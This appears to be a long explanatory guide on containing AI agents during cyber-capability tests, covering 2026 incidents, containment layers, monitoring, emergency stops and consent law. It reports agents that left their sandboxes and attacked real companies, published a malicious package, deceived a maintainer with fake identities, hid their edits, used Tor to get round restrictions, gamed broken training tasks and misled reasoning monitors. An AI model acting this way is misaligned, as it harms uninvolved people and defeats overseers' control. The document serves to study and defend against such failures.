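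An owner also has to be willing to leave a range idle. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), was able to resume most evaluation activity around the start of October. Several AISI teams worked on the changes in the meantime.

Retiring a scenario is less urgent, and its builder is probably the wrong person to decide. Marlow's head of security could stop using a scenario to rank new models once the two best models complete nearly every run, and withdraw it immediately if its solution leaks. The testers should still archive the images, task text and reference solution, because someone may later need to rerun an old model or check a disputed score.

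## How have AI agents attacked real systems during tests?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents had attacked real companies and people during cyber tests. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed. Anthropic wrongly believed its agents' environment was closed, and AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. The agents carried out the attacks without being asked to, while trying to complete their assigned tasks. In each case the testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

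### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the cyber capability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

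The trouble began two months earlier, during a training run in May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team saw signs of this at about the same time.

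On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other machines, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

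Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from runs that started in July. Resuming so quickly was probably the more harmful decision. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

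Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used login credentials they had found online to get into Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its own agents, but only because some of them had started attacking OpenAI's infrastructure. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

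### A check that did not exist

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in.

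Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the most detailed account of what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

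OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but their reading of a research paper led them to believe that the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

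Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that hacking another company was outside their assignment. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", as quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff, but none did.

### Irregular's misconfigured environment

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in six of those runs, all in an environment belonging to Irregular, the security company behind CyScenarioBench. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment online. The instructions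 also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

Irregular gave a fictional target the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke into it, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but that never led it to stop.

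Inside the simulated company, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a software package that did not exist. It created a package with that name, hid attack code in it, and published it on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to find money for a phone number before settling on a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

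An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the application was a real system.

Anthropic found the first three incidents, which date from April onwards, on 24 July, a day after starting the review. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task. Anthropic found that incident in August while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million test and training records and reported in its September assessment that it had found no other cases as severe.

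In a similar case, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reports that this environment was also online by mistake, and that the model had been told it had no internet access. The model got into the site through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for it.

These tests lacked three safeguards. A domain check would have caught the shared name, closing the internet connection would have made the name harmless, and a clear list of permitted targets might also have helped.

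In addition to Irregular's clients, Meta disclosed that a testing error had put one of its models online and that the model then exploited a flaw at another company, according to Scientific American.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with the models, so it let agents download tools from the internet. The instructions listed the simulated networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. The instructions did not specify what agents were allowed to do on the internet, or forbid them from deceiving people.

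Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts had only narrowly failed.

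One agent's actions can affect another's test. During its own test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. It also put a server containing attack code on the open internet, though nobody appears to have connected to it.

On 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert that data had left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had nothing that watched the agents' actions as they happened.

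### The cases side by side

| | OpenAI's own test | Anthropic's models at Irregular | OpenAI's model at Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended network access | Packages from a shared service, no direct internet | No internet | No internet | Open internet |
| Actual access | Internet, through the shared service | Open internet | Open internet | Open internet |
| Instructions to the agent | Exploit a given flaw and retrieve a flag | Find the flag; there is no internet access | Find hidden information; there is no internet access | Attack the named networks; nothing on how to use the internet |
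| Who noticed | Hugging Face saw the break-in; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Anthropic, in old records | Irregular | AISI's security team |
| Time to detection | 11 days after agents regained internet access in July | About three months for the earliest April case, seven for the January case | Not public | Up to three days |
| Harm | Servers, credentials and private code compromised | Several organisations' systems breached, malicious code run on 15 systems | One website breached | None found, though agents targeted real people |

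AISI's result was 10 runs in 122, or 8.2%. Anthropic's original figure was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two figures measure different things, so although AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, this doesn't mean its tests were 1,900 times as dangerous.

The 122 runs were all attempts at one hard challenge, with an open connection. The 141,006 were runs of many kinds in which Claude *could* have got online. There is no public count of how many of these had a working connection, or a task that gave the agent a reason to use it. If the count were, hypothetically, 600, six incidents would be a rate of 1%.

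The organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. AISI's total therefore includes the malicious code that the maintainer rejected, but Anthropic's might not have included a similar failure. A search of 141,006 records will also miss more than a close reading of 122, as the fourth incident showed.

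AISI's 8.2% figure combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If both models were equally prone to acting out of bounds, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some agents used what earlier agents had left behind. Four of Anthropic's six runs also hit the same company, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four separate pieces of evidence.

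### Operational error or misaligned behaviour?

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on the harness and on how the tests were run, and less on the models' alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended, including by respecting the limits they have been given. Anthropic had told Claude there was no internet, so Claude had some reason to treat what it found as part of the exercise. Cyber ranges also contain many realistic details, so a target that looks real may well be fake.

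Anthropic retreated from this view in September, writing that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its new assessment identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even though this could cause harm.

The main evidence came from restarting Mythos 5 partway through the recorded incident with some details changed. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the preceding events, were much more likely to think they came from real systems.

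In the third incident, the internal research model stopped on its own. When Anthropic reran the incident using the same method, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. This undermines Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July, based on the original outcome, that newer models might behave better.

AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the GitHub attack in a simulation. They edited the harness's summary of the agent's earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it attacked in every run.

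The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, after attacking in every run before. That result is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 31%, which is still far too high for a test connected to real people. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often after seeing clues that nobody had authorised the attack. OpenAI found that the instructions and harness its customers use could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

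The set-up matters a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models in the same set-up behave very differently. In a second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, eight models worked through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or less, and GPT-5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 didn't try, it usually cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

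These percentages are poor predictors of how the models would behave in other settings. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 delivered malicious code in only 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in only 0.3%. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, but both groups found that Mythos 5 behaved the worst of the models they tested.

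Another weakness of the simulations is that models may recognise them. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer Claude models got better results because they behave better or because they are better at spotting the test.

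Operational error and misalignment also partly overlap as explanations, because bad test design can produce misaligned models. OpenAI found that its research model had been rewarded in training for getting around broken tasks. One agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface with no such function, so it took control of the machine, changed the time that way and received full marks. This kind of probing became more common as training went on, and some of the July agents had trained while the improvised message board was running. OpenAI calls the result "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and lists impossible tasks among the causes.

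Outside reviewers have so far settled only part of this. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 of free model use, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit covered the agents' behaviour in July but not the earlier events in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so their report does little to show whether staff should have acted sooner. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI has been sharing its records with METR for a separate review.

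Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". This fits the tests at Irregular and AISI well, but OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June and the people who answered it let the run continue.

Monitoring can also fail when a model's reasoning misleads the monitor. Anthropic tested its incidents on new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the malicious package, the case that worried Anthropic most, because they too accepted Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation. Monitors that check actions as they happen, and can block them, caught this behaviour reliably.

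## How is an AI agent kept inside the range?

Testers contain an agent with several layers of control, so that if one fails, another can still hold. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before the July disclosures it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. One wrong setting at a contractor was therefore enough to give its models internet access.

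ASD recommends starting with threat modelling, which means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends limited permissions, credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and shutdown procedures that staff have tested. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice about AI agents in general. Canada followed in December with recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage they can do, as Kervin (2026) reports in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*.

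Layers of containment help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a sandbox and a second layer each fail in one run in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in about one run in a million. But if 5% of the sandbox's failures also disable the second layer, perhaps because both read the same settings file, both will fail in about one run in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. The rate may be higher still with a real agent, because it can search for weak points.

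### The virtual machine

The innermost layer is the sandbox, the machine on which the agent's commands run. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes free add-ons for Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI models. Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends in the commands that the model requests. An agent that wrecks the sandbox therefore doesn't damage the model or Inspect, which is recording the test.

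The toolkit offers Docker Compose for tests with several containers, Kubernetes for larger sets of containers that start and stop with demand, and Proxmox for virtual machines. AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests. Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent out.

AISI's accompanying protocol separates three kinds of isolation: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. A test can be strong on one and weak on another. AISI's July tests, for example, isolated the host but not the network.

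A virtual machine protects the host computer from agent code that tries to damage it or take it over, unless the code exploits a flaw in the virtualisation software itself. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings, along with new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. Anthropic also has unreleased models attack its sandboxes. It advises testers to have the model study the configuration first, then try to escape, and stop and report if it succeeds. It recommends doing this under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

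The harness needs protection too. AISI is considering how to defend Inspect against an agent that tries to attack it from inside the sandbox. Custom tools are another weak point because, according to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool call runs in Inspect's main process, and only the work the tool passes on, such as a shell command, runs in the sandbox. Anyone who writes a new tool therefore has to make sure it never runs the agent's code in the main process.

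Isolation also doesn't stop an agent from finding information already inside the range. AISI blocked all of OpenClaw's outside connections except those to language models, but the agent still worked out who was testing it from domain names and security certificates that contained the institute's name. Testers should remove such details, and any real passwords, before the agent starts.

### Network control outside the machine

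An agent often has or gains administrator rights on its own machine, which let it change any firewall rule there. Separate equipment or software that the agent can't control must therefore enforce the rules that keep it inside the range.

Straiker, a security vendor, describes a design in which a separately managed control point determines where traffic can go, which names the test's host machine can look up and which destinations are permitted. The control point also holds the emergency cut-off. The host machine has no long-lived credentials and does not have final control over its own network isolation. The design shows what keeping the controls independent of the host requires in practice, but the description is not evidence of how well it works.

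This layer protects against a misconfigured sandbox and an agent that has taken over its machine. It also protects against an agent that has escaped to the host, if the host's traffic goes through the same control point. It doesn't prevent harm through connections the testers have permitted.

Anthropic now recommends running cyber tests without internet access by default. The sandbox should connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. If the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, as Inspect does, the sandbox may not need even that connection. Anthropic also recommends verifying the configuration before every evaluation, which would have caught the open connection at Irregular.

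### Shared services and credentials

Agents need software packages, and often storage or a code repository. If many sandboxes use the same package service, one flaw in it can connect them to each other and to the internet, as happened at OpenAI. Giving each run its own isolated copy of the service prevents this. The testers fill the copy in advance, make it read-only and delete it after the run, so an agent can't use it to leave a message for the next one.

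OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges (access rights an account holds permanently), according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach adds new safeguards* (2026). It has also tried to stop a break-in at one supporting service from automatically giving wider network access. Separate copies of a service limit how far an attack can spread, but they don't make the service harder to break into, and any flaw in the original will be in every copy. They also need more storage and upkeep.

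Credentials that expire when a run ends are useless to later agents and outsiders, even if they were stolen or left behind. They do less to prevent misuse during the run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged nearly 300 actions an hour, so they could have taken almost 600 actions before a two-hour credential expired. Testers therefore also need to limit what each credential allows. A credential that can only read one folder, for example, is fairly harmless even before it expires. Neither measure protects credentials that belong to other organisations, which agents used in several of the summer's incidents.

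### Monitoring during the run

Monitoring covers misuse of access the agent is supposed to have, and it can reveal that another layer has failed. With support from the NCSC, AISI introduced live monitoring of its tests before resuming most of them. It also tightened controls on internet access and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments.

How soon a monitor responds determines what it can prevent. A review the next day can find a misconfigured sandbox, but it can't take back a malicious email the agent has already sent. Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to escape the environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects one of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

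False alarms limit how strict such a monitor can be. Suppose a run has 2,000 harmless actions and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so most runs would end early. To keep that chance below 10%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 20,000. This is difficult in a cyber range because the agent is supposed to attack machines. The monitor therefore needs a list of permitted targets and actions to distinguish an attack on the range's mail server from an attack on one outside the range.

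It makes sense to use both a model that reads the agent's actions and simple rules about network traffic. A persuasive but false explanation in the agent's reasoning can mislead the model, as happened with some of Anthropic's monitors. It has no effect on a rule that ends the run on any connection to an unlisted address.

If training penalises a model each time a monitor flags its behaviour, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid creating that incentive.

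### An emergency stop that works

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds from the decision to intervene until model output stops. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents containment as one of several defences that cover a model from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training is now done offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

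*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests more model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The software temporarily stores earlier permissions, which can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

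Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more model output until it is working again. A fault in Control Room can therefore interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. That risk seems worth accepting for tests with safeguards off, since the alternative is that an agent keeps running when nobody can stop it.

Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has started, such as a script that is scanning a network. To stop the agent fully, operators should therefore also suspend its machines, cut their network connections and revoke their credentials, while preserving the logs.

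Detection may take much longer than stopping. The headline of SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* gives 30 minutes for alerts under OpenAI's August plan. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 147 actions in 30 minutes and only three in the next 35 seconds. If alerts take that long, a faster stop button would make little difference, and testers would need controls that block an action before it happens.

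The people who receive the alert also have to use the stop, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June. Written criteria for when to use it leave less to judgement, and drills test whether it works. ASD wants operators to test emergency shutdown and be able to isolate systems or halt the test when necessary.

### How much internet should an agent have?

Internet access makes a test more realistic. Criminals can read about a flaw, download a tool or rent a server, and an agent without these options may look less capable than it would be if criminals used it. AISI allowed live access in July for this reason. But with internet access, a test that goes wrong can harm people who never agreed to take part, while the testers get the information.

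The choice is wider than on or off.

| Access | What a test can measure | What it leaves out | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attacks using the model's knowledge and the tools supplied | Looking things up and finding new tools | Lowest, if the other layers hold |
| Cached copies | Research and use of public tools, with the same material in every run | Recent pages, online accounts and contact with people | Low, if the copy has no live connection |
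| Approved list | Use of current information and selected live services | Anything that depends on other sites | Moderate, because approved sites can be misused |
| Supervised live access | Nearly everything an online attacker could do | Actions that supervisors block | Highest |

**No internet access** is enough for many questions. An agent that breaks into a simulated company offline has shown that it can, and it could probably still do so with internet access. A failure is less informative, because the agent may have failed only for lack of a manual. Testers can reduce this problem by supplying plenty of tools and documents.

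**Cached copies** are stored versions of web pages and software. OpenAI's frontier models now use a stored version of the web during training, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). Caches also help with measurement because every model sees the same pages and testers can leave out published solutions to the range. When an agent requests a missing page, the request should fail and leave a record. If many runs fail after requests for the same manual, testers can add it and try again.

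Testers can't use a cache to find out whether an agent would open an account, rent a server or deceive a stranger. They can simulate some of the sites and people involved, such as a code-sharing site with invented maintainers, but an agent may recognise them as fake.

An approved list of sites may be less safe than it appears. Almost any list of sites that a programmer needs would include GitHub and PyPI, and agents misused both this summer. The list therefore has to cover actions as well as addresses, so that permission to read a public project doesn't include permission to propose changes to it. If the network control can't enforce that difference reliably, a cached copy is the better choice.

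**Supervised live access** is the only option that measures how an agent deals with the real internet, including services that change while it uses them. But the supervision has to be fast enough to prevent harm. A person watching several agents can't read and understand hundreds of actions an hour, so in practice a program must block actions and the person must handle the doubtful cases. Anthropic's guidance allows internet access in some tests of unreleased models, after Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope runs.

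Running the same tasks at two levels of access shows how much realism the extra access adds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 12 of 40 runs offline and 26 of 40 with a cache. The cache clearly mattered, and the offline result alone would have understated the threat. If a small, closely supervised live trial then produced about the same success rate as the cache, testers would have little reason to expose outsiders again. They should have a strong reason for running even that trial, and frequent success with the cache is not enough.

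### What can written instructions do?

Clear instructions reduce unsanctioned actions. Anthropic recommends that every prompt list the permitted targets and actions and the limits of the network. It also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no internet access. If someone leaves a connection open, as happened at Irregular, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.

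Instructions also make the other layers more useful. A monitor can compare the agent's actions with the written scope, and testers learn more about the model when it breaks an explicit rule than when it breaks an ambiguous one.

An instruction only changes what an agent is likely to do, while a firewall limits what it can do. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in simulation despite an explicit order not to. Even a very effective instruction may not be enough over many runs. Suppose agents act out of bounds in 8% of runs and better wording cuts that a hundredfold, to 0.08%. Testers could expect about 0.1 such runs in 122, but 8 in 10,000.

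Long runs add to the problem because the harness may replace earlier text with a summary that omits a limit, or the agent may read a document in the range that contains conflicting instructions. The harness can repeat the rules throughout the run, but this helps more with omitted limits than with conflicting instructions. ASD warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, some of which are deliberately absent in a safeguards-off test.

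### A proposed test at Marlow Parcels

Marlow's testers propose 20 two-hour runs against the five-machine range to find out whether a new agent, with its misuse filters off, could steal the customer records. They ask for live internet access because a real attacker would have it.

They begin with threat modelling, and list what the agent will have and how it could cause harm with each item.

| What the agent has | Possible harm | Main control | If that control fails |
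|---|---|---|---|
| A command line | Takes over the host computer | A fresh virtual machine on a server with no other use | The outer network control also blocks the host |
| Live internet, as requested | Attacks a real company or deceives someone | No live connection | Blocked traffic triggers an automatic stop |
| Passwords found in the range | Tries them on Marlow's real systems | Invented passwords that work nowhere else | No route leads to the real network |
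| A source of software packages | Leaves files for later agents | A separate read-only copy for each run | The reset deletes the copy |
| Contact with the harness | Reads the flag or alters the record | The harness runs outside the sandbox | A second system keeps its own log |

**Network access.** After consulting the table, the testers change their request. Stealing the records may require research and public tools, but not contact with real people or services. They choose a cached copy of software documentation, published flaws and common security tools, all from a fixed date. If the agent steals the records in 14 of 20 runs, they know it can, and live access wouldn't change that conclusion. If it never succeeds, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. They would then check which missing pages it had requested before considering anything riskier.

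**Stop criteria.** The run ends automatically if any of these happens:

- A machine in the range tries to contact an address outside it.
- The agent tries to reach the harness or the host computer.
- Someone or something uses a credential that doesn't belong to the current run.
- The monitor or the log stops working for more than 10 seconds.
- The run reaches its limit on time or tokens.

When a run reaches its time or token limit, which is normal, the next run can start. Any of the other events pauses the remaining runs, because the same fault may affect them. The team can't restart the test until someone outside the team has reviewed what happened. The person on duty can also stop a run without first giving a reason. The test takes 40 hours with one run at a time, so Marlow can have someone on duty throughout.

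Before the first run, the testers practice stopping one. They run a harmless script that tries to contact an outside address belonging to Marlow. The network control blocks the attempt and the model stops after 20 seconds, but the script keeps running for nine minutes because nobody has configured the system to suspend the machine. The testers add that step and repeat the test until the model, the machine and the network traffic all stop within a minute. They also check that the run stops if they switch off the monitor.

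For sign-off, the testers give Marlow's head of security the threat model, the drill results, proof that the range can be solved and a short statement of the remaining risks. OpenAI is moving towards something similar for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". After its August pause, OpenAI also assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

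An engineer who didn't design the test checks the evidence, and the head of security then approves or refuses the test. The approval lists the model version, the range version, the network setting and the dates, and it lapses if any of them changes. If the testers want live access for even one run, they must prepare a new threat model and get a new approval.

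## When is an attack on an AI system, or by one, authorised?

An attack on a computer is a lawful test only if whoever controls access to that computer has agreed to it. Marlow's head of security could approve the test in the five-machine range because Marlow owned every machine in it. An agent that gets out of the range reaches machines whose owners have not agreed to the test.

### Consent in US and UK law

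The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

The Act doesn't define "without authorization", so courts have had to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, even though his reason was improper, because he was entitled to use the database. The test is whether that part of the computer was open to the person. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to close it or whether that takes a technical barrier. The question matters to red teams because their limits are often set only in a document.

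Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant made a computer do something in order to get access to a program or data, that the access was unauthorised, and that the defendant knew it was. Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right. Control is a more useful test than ownership, since a company that rents a server can usually consent to an attack on its own website hosted there.

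A good motive is no defence under section 1, so a researcher who knowingly breaks into a hospital's system to warn the hospital commits the same offence as someone who breaks in to steal data. Dan Jarvis, the UK security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was considering a legal defence for security researchers.

Both laws are hard to apply to attacks on AI models. Someone who logs in to a chatbot with their own account and persuades it to break its rules has arguably not accessed anything that was closed to them, although they have probably broken the developer's terms. Someone who plants text that makes Marlow's assistant hand over another company's files has a much weaker argument that their access was authorised, because those files were closed to them. Courts have given little guidance on where to draw the line between these cases.

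### What should an authorisation contain?

In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its security, including that of its buildings. Police arrested two of the firm's testers inside a county courthouse at night, and they were charged with burglary. The testers had a letter from the state, but the county owned the building, and its sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges about four months later. People testing computer systems can easily make the same mistake of relying on permission from a client that does not own the target.

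Red teams try to prevent unauthorised attacks with rules of engagement, a written agreement on what they may attack, how and when, and who can stop them. Suppose Marlow hires an outside red team to attack its live network, including the AI assistant at the security desk.

| Entry | What Marlow's agreement contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A director signs for Marlow's machines, and the web host agrees separately | Permission from someone with no power to give it |
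| Scope | A list of addresses, each checked against its owner; the payment processor is excluded | An attack on a company with a similar name |
| Methods | Planted text and stolen passwords allowed; no deceiving customers, no flooding the website | A dispute over whether a trick was fair |
| Dates | 9 to 20 March, 8 am to 6 pm | Staff dismissing a real attack as part of the test |
| Data | Testers may open ten customer records as proof, and keep no copies | A test that becomes a data breach |
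| Stop authority | Marlow's head of security or the red team's leader, by telephone, without giving a reason | An argument about whether to stop |
| Contacts | Numbers that someone answers day and night, including at the web host | Nobody knowing whom to warn |

Agreements written for conventional tests can leave gaps when the target contains a model. Permission to trick staff doesn't clearly cover planting a sentence for an AI assistant to read. If the assistant has a memory, the sentence may keep affecting it after the test ends, so the agreement should require the testers to remove it. If the assistant sends what it reads to an outside model provider, customer records that testers open as proof of access may end up in that provider's logs.

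When the attacker is an AI agent, the agreement can name a person responsible for it and treat the agent's actions as the red team's own. This settles who pays if the agent deletes Marlow's delivery records, but it doesn't bind outsiders, because the two companies can't consent on their behalf.

### Whose consent does a test need?

Consent is simple in a closed range because one organisation controls every machine and the customers are fictional, so one signature can cover the whole test. If a contractor hosts the range, the contractor signs too.

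Each outside connection adds someone whose agreement the testers need. A company that keeps its website on a rented cloud server can authorise attacks on its own software, but not on the equipment it shares with the host's other customers. Large hosts usually publish rules on this. Amazon, for example, lets customers test listed services without asking first, but sets separate conditions for simulated attacks that flood a system with traffic.

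A model provider is in a similar position. Marlow can let a red team attack its assistant, but not the provider's servers. The provider's terms may also forbid some of the red team's prompts, and an automatic filter could then suspend Marlow's account during the exercise, leaving the security desk without its assistant. The testers should get the provider's written agreement first.

On the open internet, nobody can give permission on everyone's behalf. Reading a public web page is normally fine, but finding a password on one doesn't give an agent permission to use it. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI's July instructions left out what agents were prohibited from doing online. But even explicit rules could not have authorised the attack on the GitHub maintainer, because only the maintainer and GitHub could have agreed to it.

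### Researchers without an invitation

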